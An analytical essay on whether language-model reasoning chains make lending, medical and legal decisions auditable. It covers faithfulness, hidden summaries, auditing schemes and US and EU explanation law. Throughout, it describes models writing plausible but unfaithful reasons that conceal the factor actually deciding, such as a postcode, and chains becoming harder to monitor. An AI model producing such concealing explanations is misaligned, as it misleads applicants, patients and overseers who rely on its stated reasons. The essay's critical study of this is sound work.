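# Reasoning Chains as Grounds for Trust in Legal, Medical and Financial AI Decisions

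## What is a reasoning chain, and what makes it traceable or decomposable?

A reasoning chain, usually called a chain of thought by researchers, is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before or along with its answer. Large language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people in law, medicine and finance increasingly use them to help with decisions about particular clients, patients and borrowers. If a model answers only "refuse the loan", a credit officer has no reasoning to check. A reasoning chain seems to show how the model reached its answer, and many developers and researchers treat it as a record that people can audit. Whether it can serve as one depends on what kind of text it is and how the model produces it.

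### How a model writes a chain

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the user's question and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers, which perform mathematical operations on long lists of numbers. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, compares a reasoning chain to a scratch pad. The model writes an intermediate step, and that text then goes back through all the layers to help produce the next one. Raschka, who writes about the engineering of language models, gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, goes back, and tries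 3 and 7.

The written steps can affect the answer, because each one becomes input to everything the model writes after it. But most of the computation never becomes text. The model runs a full pass through its layers to produce each token, and on an easy question those passes may determine the answer before the model has written any explanation. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the model used the chain to reach its answer or reached the answer without it.

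Newer designs may do more of their reasoning outside the written chain. Kahn reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs part of its network several times before it produces any text. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the chain legible, and Raschka doubts that it hides much reasoning. Whatever the cause, OpenAI concedes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's chains are harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

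People first got chains by using prompts such as "think step by step". Reasoning models learn to write them through a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as one in mathematics or coding, and the training algorithm makes text of the kind that led to right answers more likely. Long chains with checking and backtracking tend to become more common because they end in right answers more often. OpenAI launched its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives the length of reasoning chains as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

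This scheme rewards the model for its answer, regardless of whether the chain accurately describes how the model reached it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, make the same criticism of current training in general.

### Four texts that people call "the reasoning"

A bank that wants to audit a decision needs to know whether it has the raw chain or a summary. The raw chain is the text the model wrote before giving its answer. A summary is a shorter version that the provider prepares for customers, often with a second model.

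A justification is a set of reasons that a model writes to defend an answer it has already reached. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table (something near 36 plus something near 60). When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup.

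Many systems now work as agents, meaning that the model can run searches and call other software, and a log records these actions. *Thinking Mode*, a developer guide from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows a chain and a log side by side for a user who asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. In the chain, the model writes that it must first find tomorrow's date. The log shows a call to a date function, which returns today's date, and then a call to a weather function for the following day. A log is strong evidence because ordinary software produces it and an auditor can often rerun the query. But it proves only that the model fetched a document, and the document may not have affected the decision.

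Most customers of the big American providers never see a raw chain. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states as of late November 2026 that no setting returns it. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the field is empty unless they request the summary. Tool calls are returned separately. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides a summary on request, according to its June 2026 guide. That guide predates GPT-6, but Raschka, writing after Astra's release, still describes OpenAI as hiding most of its reasoning traces. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same summaries-only policy for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. DeepSeek returns the raw chain.

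According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return a summary instead. OpenAI exposes the raw chain in gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. However, in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), it tells developers not to show that text to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions.

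If a lender asks one of these models to give numbered reasons with each decision, those reasons usually come after a hidden chain that has probably reached a decision already. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no way to switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic offers none on Claude Fable 5.2, although Claude may skip the thinking on simple requests. The numbered reasons may match the hidden chain closely, but they are nearer to a justification than to a raw chain, and the lender can check them only against a summary of it. Asking for the hidden text may not work, because Anthropic warns that its newest models might refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

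### A loan refusal in four steps

Take an invented case. An applicant asks for a loan that would cost $500 a month, and the model refuses with this chain:

1. The applicant earns $4,000 a month (line 12 of the file, payslips).
2. Existing debts cost the applicant $1,400 a month (line 19, credit report).
3. With the new loan (line 4, application form), payments would come to $1,900, or 47.5% of income.
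4. The lender's policy caps payments at 40% of income (line 31, policy extract), so the application fails.

The file also contains the applicant's postcode, on line 7. No step mentions it.

This chain is traceable because a reader can follow each step back to a source. It is also decomposable because a reader can check each step separately. A clerk can compare the first step with the payslips without knowing lending policy, and anyone with a calculator can confirm the percentage. A chain can have one property without the other. "Taking lines 1 to 31 together, the risk is too high" points to sources but has no separate steps to check. Someone could investigate the ​separate claim that "people who change jobs often tend to default", but it has no source in the file.

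Researchers have designed auditing systems around both properties. *TRUST* (2025) cuts chains into minimal units and distributes them to computer programs, language models and human auditors, who verify their units independently. *TRUST* (2026), which describes a framework of the same name, has programs search databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis for the cases a legal AI cites, to catch invented precedents. Checks like these find real errors. If the credit report put the debts at $400 and the model had written $1,400, anyone who opened line 19 would notice. But such a check compares the chain with the file, and something other than the chain may have produced the model's decision.

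### Correct, plausible, faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well it convinces people, while faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Correctness is separate from both. In the loan case, a decision is correct if it is the one the facts and the lender's policy call for.

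Suppose the model would have approved someone with identical figures from a different postcode, and would have refused this applicant even with payments at 30% of income. All four steps are still true, each still points to its line in the file, and refusal was still the right answer under the lender's policy, so a credit officer who audits the chain will pass it. The chain is correct, plausible, traceable and decomposable, but it is unfaithful because the postcode decided the case. *TRUST* (2025) promises confidence guarantees for both the correctness and the faithfulness of a chain, but it is hard to see how checking these four steps one by one could guarantee faithfulness.

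A chain can also be faithful and wrong. If the model misread debts of $400 as $1,400, wrote down the wrong figure and refused the loan because of it, the chain would report the model's reasoning accurately, but the applicant should have had the loan. Or the model might write "this postcode has many defaults, so refuse" and refuse for exactly that reason. A competent credit officer would immediately find that chain unconvincing, but an auditor should want to see it more than any other. A developer could make such chains disappear without changing any decisions by training the model to write reasons that reviewers like.

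Shen and colleagues labeled 1,183 chains from four models, on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general fact, and found both faithful and unfaithful chains among right and wrong answers alike. The answer was correct and the chain faithful in 605 cases, and neither was true in 204. Another 185 chains were unfaithful but ended in the right answer, and 189 were faithful but ended in a wrong one. So 23% of the right answers came with an unfaithful chain. The exact figure calls for caution, because two experts assigned the labels by reading the chains for signs such as skipped steps.

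Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness this way, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The two experts' close agreement shows only that they were looking for the same signs.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation, because the judge has no reason to look further.

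### Four conditions for faithfulness

"True reasoning process" is a vague standard for judging a text. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

Causal relevance is a property of individual steps. If someone replaced step 2 of the loan chain with its opposite (the applicant has hardly any debts) and the model still refused the loan, step 2 would be causally irrelevant, even if it were true.

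Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the written reasoning, not on something the reasoning conceals. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle whose sides measure 5, 12 and 13 cm, giving a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The refusal that depended on the postcode fails in the same way.

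A chain is complete only if it discloses every factor that was critical to the outcome. A model might refuse because of both the 47.5% and the postcode, when neither would have been enough alone. If the chain mentions only the 47.5%, it is incomplete, even though the conclusion depends on the written steps.

Reasoning is sound if it meets the standards of its field, such as logic or legal constraints. The chain with the postcode as its stated reason can satisfy the three causal conditions and still be unsound if the lender's rules forbid using postcodes.

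Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about soundness. They write that it is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Taken literally, this would make the openly postcode-based chain unfaithful just because its reason is bad, which does not fit Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. For an audit, it seems better to judge soundness separately, because a chain that accurately reports a bad reason lets the lender find out about it.

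A chain can meet these conditions without reporting everything that happened inside the model. A large model can perform billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single token, and a transcript of them would explain nothing to a credit officer. Barez and colleagues ask for a causal abstraction, a simplified account that identifies the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they relate. The chain can leave out how the model calculated that 1,900 is 47.5% of 4,000, provided that different figures would have changed the decision in the way the chain implies. But it must include the postcode, because changing the postcode changes the decision.

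Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum falls in between. Barez and colleagues count the hidden shortcut as a failure of completeness, but consider chains with this fault lossy rather than false, and useful once someone has validated them. That seems generous, since the explanation described schoolbook addition when the model had used a lookup.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to leave information out. On some inputs it will therefore differ from what the model did, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. A lender might find, for instance, that a model's chains are dependable for applicants far above the 40% limit but much less so for those close to it, where a postcode could more easily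 change the decision.

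## Why are reasoning chains said to make AI decisions auditable?

The argument for auditing chains starts from what these professions already do. A judge writes an opinion, a doctor keeps notes, and a US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why. Developers want to hold AI models to the same practice. Few of them spell out the whole argument, but it has four parts:

1. Law, medicine and finance already expect reasons for a decision.
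2. A reasoning chain gives the model's reasons.
3. A reviewer can check those reasons one step at a time.
4. If every step passes, the reviewer can trust the decision.

Few dispute that decisions in law, medicine and finance are expected to come with reasons. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search systems, points out that Brazil's constitution makes a court decision void without them. Step-by-step checking also works, at least for chains like the four-step loan refusal, which a clerk can compare with the file.

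Only the claim that a chain gives the model's reasons assumes faithfulness. A "reason" for refusing a loan can mean a fact that supports refusal or whatever made the model refuse. As the postcode example showed, a reviewer who checks the steps can learn whether the stated reasons support the refusal, but not whether they caused it.

Sometimes it doesn't matter how the model reached its decision. The lender's 40% cap settles the loan case, so if the figures are right, the refusal is right too. But two doctors can agree on every finding and still disagree about whether to operate, and a model could probably write a plausible chain for either choice. Checking the steps would not show which choice was better. The reviewer would have to trust how the model weighed the findings, which the chain reveals only if it is faithful.

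### Four uses of a chain

Whether a chain needs to be faithful also depends on what someone wants to do with it.

A sound argument that settles the question is enough for checking an answer. For example, a doctor who sees a stroke-risk score with the points listed for each condition can compare the list with the patient's notes and add up the points. This check works even if the model did not add them up the same way.

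Finding the cause of an error does require a faithful reasoning chain. Suppose a lender discovers that its model refused a creditworthy applicant, and the reasoning chain lists debts of $1,400 when the applicant's file lists $400. An engineer would naturally repair the software that reads credit reports. If the postcode caused the refusal, the model will go on refusing people from that area after the repair.

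If a chain is merely checkable, an applicant can contest errors in it, such as a wrong debt figure. But the lender might correct the figure and get the same refusal because the model also used a factor missing from the chain, such as a postcode, and the applicant cannot object to that factor without knowing about it. *CoreThink* (2025), which proposes a different method of machine reasoning, cites a 2023 legal analysis by Wasserman-Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach as concluding that explanations produced after the fact often fail to serve purposes such as due process.

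How much a reasoning chain helps to assign responsibility depends on whose responsibility is at issue. A doctor who approves a model's recommendation has to answer for whether the stated reasons justified it, and a sound recorded argument helps show that they did. Dividing the blame between the hospital and the developer is harder because it requires finding out what caused the mistake.

Vendors tend not to distinguish between these uses. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells the AI product CoCounsel to lawyers, accountants and auditors, promises "a reviewable trail of what the system did and what it relied on". It says that the trail should let a regulator, court or auditor judge whether a result is reliable and defensible, and that accountability stays with the human professional. The company is describing its own standard and gives no test results. A log can show what the system did, but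 not which of the retrieved sources affected the answer.

### Three systems that write professional-looking reasons

Law students learn to argue in syllogisms, with a legal rule as the major premise, the facts as the minor premise and the judgment as the conclusion. In *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang and Yang (2023) explained this format to GPT-3 in a sentence and asked it to name the crime in real Chinese cases. In one case, a man kicked another to the ground and forced him to hand over a phone worth 840 yuan. GPT-3 correctly labelled this "robbery" when prompted with the syllogism, but "theft and assault" when told only to think step by step.

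With the syllogism prompt, the model was right in 68.5% of 800 cases, compared with 58.75% with step-by-step prompting and 64.5% when it gave no reasons. Jiang and Yang had chosen eight common charges on which the model already did fairly well. They write that the method "significantly enhances the explainability of models" and that people can use the reasoning to verify a judgment afterwards.

Jiang and Yang's examples of errors show that a reviewer can find a mistake in a reasoning chain without knowing whether it affected the verdict. In one robbery case, the model named the right crime but cited Article 266 of China's Criminal Law instead of Article 263. A reviewer who looked up the article would catch the mistake, but since the verdict was still right, the article number probably had little to do with it. In another case, the model wrote that negligently causing serious injury counts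 as intentional injury, and then gave the wrong verdict. Jiang and Yang did not test whether the false rule caused the error or the model would have answered "intentional injury" anyway and wrote a rule to fit.

In *Domaino1s*, Chu, Tan and colleagues (2025) worry that people in finance and law won't act on answers that come without reasons. They trained two versions of Qwen-2.5, a small open model, on about 2,000 reasoning chains each, all written by GPT-4o. The finance chains had ten parts, including valuation, investor sentiment, risks and overall impact, and the legal chains had four: summary, reasoning, evidence and conclusion. As the model writes, software uses the probabilities the model assigned to the words of each step to measure how improbable the step was, and has the model rewrite it if it was too improbable. This improves accuracy slightly, but it favors steps to which the model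 assigns high probability, and these may not be the steps that determine its answer.

To measure explainability, Chu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 7 for completeness, safety and factual accuracy. The finance model averaged 6.359, the highest score of any model they tested. It predicted from five days of tweets whether a stock would rise or fall the next day, and was right 51.98% of the time, barely better than chance. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may give a wrong answer a high score when its logic is clear, so the score measures something close to plausibility. In one shortened chain that they present as a success, the model describes "negative operational, strategic, and market pressures" on Apple and then correctly predicts a rise, but it's hard to see from those lines why it predicted one.

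The legal version did better. It averaged 78.33% on nine sets of legal questions, against 73.86% for the model it started from. When Chu and colleagues removed key facts from some questions, a rival legal model kept guessing and got 26.2% right, while theirs usually declined to answer. That is good evidence that its answers depend on the facts in the question, but they could depend on those facts without depending on the written steps.

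*CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiagnosisGPT, a model whose reasoning chain is supposed to mirror a physician's thinking. The model summarizes the symptoms, and a separate search program picks likely candidates from 9,604 diseases. The model then compares each candidate with the symptoms and gives it a confidence figure. If the highest figure is above a set threshold, the model makes a diagnosis. Otherwise, it asks the patient about another symptom.

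The confidence figure in this chain is designed to determine whether the model outputs a diagnosis or another question. On a test set of 1,148 real cases, raising the confidence threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the average number of questions from 0.7 to 3.1 and accuracy from 61.3% to 64.5%. It is less clear whether the written comparison of diseases produces the confidence figures, because Chen and colleagues did not change the comparison to see whether the figures moved. They did check that the comparison covered the symptoms and candidate diseases, and that higher confidence went with higher accuracy.

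DiagnosisGPT's training method gives some reason for doubt. GPT-4 wrote the example chains for invented patients whose disease was already known. Whenever it put too much confidence in a wrong disease, the researchers made it rethink until its confidence levels were acceptable. DiagnosisGPT may have learned from these examples to reason towards a diagnosis, or only to write analysis that fits one. A later survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), nevertheless repeats that the model "generates a transparent diagnostic chain".

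### How TRUST splits a chain among auditors

These three systems leave the checking to whoever reads the chain. *TRUST* organizes it, by cutting the chain up and sending the pieces to different auditors. Applied to the loan refusal, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A language model sorts the text into five levels. The goal is to decide the application, the strategy is to apply the lender's policy, and the tactic is to work out payments as a share of income. Below these come individual steps, such as reading the debt figure, and operations, such as dividing 1,900 by 4,000.
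2. It cuts each level into small units and rates their difficulty.
3. It records how the units are connected. The 47.5%, for example, depends on the debt figure.
4. It assigns the units to auditors. Ordinary programs get the arithmetic, language models get the easier steps, and people get the hard ones.
5. It checks the resulting diagram for circular reasoning and stray units.
6. Several auditors vote on each unit. They have to lock in their votes before anyone reveals theirs, so that they can't copy each other.
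7. A unit passes if enough of its auditors approve it, and a weighted count of the units decides whether the whole chain passes.

The 2026 version of *TRUST* adds that when a unit fails, everything that depends on it fails too. If the debt figure were wrong, the system would reject the 47.5% without anyone rechecking the division.

The framework's verdicts were 72.4% accurate on 200 chains with labeled steps, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models. In a small trial, 15 computer science doctoral students joined the automated auditors to check ten school mathematics problems. The combined system scored 0.89 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.77 for human auditors alone, but school mathematics problems are very different from medical charts or loan files.

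Splitting the chain among auditors makes it harder to check whether the chain is faithful. To protect the developer's secrets, each auditor sees only a fragment, without the full context or the conclusion. No auditor, including the one checking the debt figure, can notice that the chain never mentions the postcode. That omission would be hard to spot even with the whole chain.

*TRUST* gives a medical example to show why the reasoning needs auditing as well as the answer. A model must calculate the stroke risk of a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat, high blood pressure and diabetes. Two reasoning chains reach the correct score of 2. One applies all eight scoring rules correctly. The other confuses the man's age with his weight, skips a rule, merges two others, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test even though the notes state it outright. This second chain would pass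 an audit of the score but fail an audit of the steps.

But *TRUST* also predicts that the model behind the bad chain would fail with other patients, such as one with a normal kidney test. That follows only if the model inferred high blood pressure from the kidney test. If it took the diagnosis from the notes and described its reasoning poorly, it might score the next patient correctly. Similarly, a model that writes eight perfect steps may have used a shortcut that will fail in later cases. The audit finds faults in the text, and predicting the model's behavior from them requires assuming that the text is faithful to how the model reached its decision.

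### How often researchers rely on chains this way

Barez and colleagues tried to measure how common this assumption is. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, as of June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. The oldest dated from April 2024. They gave GPT-4o excerpts from each paper and had it assign the paper one of five levels.

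Papers at level 0 make no claim that chains explain a model. Papers at level 1 use words such as "interpretable", but deleting those words would change nothing of substance. Papers at level 2 present chains to people as explanations, but none of their methods or results depend on the chains being accurate. At level 3, part of the method depends on that accuracy, as when researchers diagnose a model's errors by reading its chains. Papers at level 4 rely on chains for safety, for example by arguing that a medical system is fit for use because doctors can see its reasoning. GPT-4o had to separate the upper levels from the lower ones by considering which of a paper's claims would be false if chains did not reflect the model's computation.

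GPT-4o classified 18.6% of the papers as level 3 and 3.1% as level 4, so 21.7% made claims that depend on the chains being faithful. Another 15.2% were at level 2. The monthly figures showed no decline. The top two levels included 14 of 35 papers (40%) in medicine and 3 of 13 (23%) in law and finance.

The law and finance figure is very weak evidence because one paper more or less would change it by almost eight percentage points, and it barely differs from the overall rate. The medical figure is more convincing but still comes from only 35 papers. Barez and colleagues added further automated and manual checks for these fields.

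The overall figure may be too high. One of the researchers classified 100 papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's 80% of the time. But GPT-4o put ten papers at level 3 or 4 that the researcher placed lower, nine of them at level 0. Most of these used chains as part of a method but never claimed that the chains explained anything. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 papers at level 3 or 4, the same rate as in the full set, the researcher rejected nearly half of those labels. The true share could then be closer to one in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged at those levels.

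Most researchers who work on interpretability don't rely on reasoning chains either. Barez and colleagues looked at 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal and found that 20 used the chain itself to interpret the model, while 165 did not involve chains.

### Does it matter where a good argument came from?

Some researchers think the demand for faithfulness is a mistake. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, propose that a model should state its result and then justify it. They borrow a distinction from legal theory between arriving at an answer and defending it. Lawyers often put the conclusion first and then give the rule and the analysis. Readers judge a mathematician's published proof by whether it holds, even though it may look nothing like the work that led to it.

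Qian and colleagues tested a prompt that tells a model to commit to an answer, ground it in specific facts, defend it and restate it. They used four fairly small open models on yes-or-no questions in law, medicine and finance. Accuracy was 83.9% with this prompt, 78.6% when the models reasoned before answering and 80.9% when they gave no reasons. On a legal task about hearsay evidence, however, accuracy with the prompt was only 54.5%.

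One merit of the proposal is that nobody who asks for a justification should mistake it for a record of how the model decided. For a question that the rules settle, like the loan case, the justification also gives a reviewer everything needed to check the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a similar defense from medicine, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can still use it to verify the diagnosis.

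They reply that such explanations can invite too much trust and hide systematic errors. A model that copies from similar cases will go wrong when a patient only looks similar, and nothing in the textbook explanation will reveal the mistake. These explanations are also one-sided. A court that reads a lawyer's brief knows that the other side will file one too, while a loan officer usually gets a single justification from a system that might have justified the opposite answer just as fluently. Qian and colleagues themselves warn that a well-structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing. Their quality measures would not catch this, because they rely on surface features such as technical terms and phrases like "based on", and a response with factual errors can score well.

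Others defend the faithfulness of chains. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that critics confuse unfaithful chains with incomplete ones. They found that a hint the chain never mentions can still affect the answer through the written steps. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false account, but it doesn't help the loan applicant much, because leaving out the postcode defeats the audit whether the chain is called unfaithful or incomplete.

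### Human experts rationalize too

Another defense of reasoning chains is that people explain their decisions no better. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own choices without knowing what influenced them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes legal critics' long-standing complaint that judgments are simply a judge's policy preferences presented as law. *Judge AI* (2026), an experiment comparing GPT's decisions with those of human judges, reports that sympathy seems to have influenced the judges, but that they avoided mentioning it in their reasons. If society accepts written opinions from such judges, it may seem unfair to expect more of an AI.

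Barez and colleagues give three reasons for the higher standard. People in critical professions face cross-examination against documents and other direct evidence, while developers often present chains without any such check. Training doesn't normally separate what people say from what they think, but a developer can cause that separation in a model, even by accident, by rewarding reasoning that looks good. Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation in ways that would be illegal or immoral if applied to a person's thoughts.

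The last of these is weaker than it sounds, because Barez and colleagues also concede that the methods for examining models are expensive and scale poorly. A bank that buys access to a commercial model can't use them without the provider's help. The point about cross-examination is stronger, but it is a reason to cross-examine models too, and nothing prevents a lender from doing that.

The comparison with judges also supports less than its defenders claim, because courts do not treat a judge's opinion as proof of what caused the decision. Courts allow appeals and require judges to withdraw from cases in which they have an interest, and researchers compare sentences across thousands of defendants to look for bias that judges would not admit in their opinions. The comparison therefore supports reading a model's reasons as arguments and looking elsewhere for evidence about causes. That evidence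 should be easier to get from a model. A lender can run the same loan file through a model a hundred times with a different postcode, while a judge cannot decide a case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision.

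## What do law and professional rules require an explanation to show?

Some legal and professional rules require an explanation to state the true cause of a decision, such as the factor that led a lender to refuse a loan. Others require a basis that a professional can review, or only a record of what happened. A reasoning chain that gives sound reasons but omits the deciding one can satisfy the rules on review or record-keeping, but it breaks those that require the true cause. US consumer credit law has the clearest rule requiring the true cause.

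### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to give the applicant an adverse action notice that states the specific reasons or explains how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender.

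A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car (the CFPB's example), just because the applicant would find it odd. The regulation also supplies sample forms with common reasons to tick. If the lender's real reason is not on the form, ticking a different reason does not comply with the regulation, according to its Appendix C, as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

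Suppose the lender in the postcode example sent a notice saying that payments would be too high for the applicant's income. The statement would be true, but the notice would be inaccurate because the postcode decided the case. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, conclude that the law requires notices to be faithful to the lender's model. They point out that Congress wanted notices partly because it believed lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. Notices can't have that effect if a lender may substitute an innocent reason for the real one.

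The commentary requires little detail, however. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough where a ten-step reasoning chain would not be. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

It is less clear how the commentary applies to a language model. The reasons must be factors that the system scored, if the lender used a scoring system, or factors that the person deciding actually reviewed, if it relied on human judgment. A language model that reads a whole file is neither a conventional scorecard nor a person, but the general requirement of accuracy covers every lender, so a lender using one probably still has to give accurate reasons. If a lender combines scoring with judgment, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. For example, a lender could use ordinary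 software to apply its 40% cap before passing the file to the model. If the applicant failed at that stage, the payment ratio would be the true reason for the refusal, however the postcode might have affected the model's output.

Even a lender that wants to be accurate has to decide which factors were "principal". Shanklin and colleagues examine a method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, which compares a refused applicant with an approved one and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors. The result depends on which approved applicant is used. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a profile well inside the approved range, but one of the CFPB's suggested methods uses applicants at or just above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison close to the passing score, because it shows applicants where they fell short of the standard they had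 to meet.

They also give an example in which the way the method divides points makes the notice misleading. A short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any points alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would remove all 4 points. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

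So two careful lenders could give different reasons for the same refusal, and both could reasonably argue that their notices were faithful. But neither could justify leaving out a postcode that alone decided the outcome.

The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on complex algorithms, but not the regulation or the official commentary. A 2022 circular told lenders they could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A 2023 circular dealt with lenders who relied too heavily on the sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It criticized some guidance for misreading the law but did not single out these circulars, and it called the withdrawals "not necessarily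 final". It also announced that it would reduce enforcement, so lenders now run less risk of the CFPB challenging an inaccurate statement of reasons.

The rules also changed on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a new rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) describes the test as a tool for finding unintended bias. According to Shanklin and colleagues, lenders must still give reasons and still may not intentionally treat people differently. Accurate notices probably matter more as a result, because a regulator enforcing this Act can no longer rely on outcome statistics alone.

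From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require lenders to disclose their use of AI, show applicants the data behind a refusal and let them correct it, according to American Banker's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has also adopted rules that extend to those two activities. Seeing the data should help applicants find errors, but a printout of the whole file would include the postcode without showing that it had decided the case.

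### European rights to an explanation

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the company had reached its assessment. On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Case C-203/22 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

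The Court suggested that a company might comply by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over its algorithm or describing every computation isn't enough. The loan chain implies such a statement, that the applicant would have got the loan if payments had been less than 40% of income. In the postcode example this is false, because the model would have refused the same applicant at 30%. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

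The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A lender therefore probably could not avoid the right by having an officer sign off on each refusal if the officer simply follows the model's recommendation.

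The revised Consumer Credit Directive covers more cases, because it applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Since November 20, 2026, consumers have been able to request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and have the lender review the decision. A review may help the loan applicant more than the explanation does, if the reviewer does more than reread the four steps.

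The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or help judges interpret facts and law. Article 12 requires these systems to keep automatic logs. Article 13 requires developers to make them transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and override it. These articles require records and the means of review, but not a reasoning chain. A chain that omitted the postcode would be a poor tool for oversight, because the officer could not tell from it that the decision should be overridden.

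Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A strict court could count the postcode as a main element. But the article concerns the decision made by the organization using the AI, so a lender could argue that it had complied by describing the model's place in its process and citing its 40% policy. The right also does little for patients, because its list of covered uses omits most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates through medical device law.

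The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for all these provisions to take effect. In March 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each backed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that it applies sooner. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the chapter facing postponement.

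### What a doctor must be able to review

Since 2016, the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from its definition of a medical device, so its developers do not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must make recommendations to health professionals and must not analyze medical images or signals. It must also let those professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

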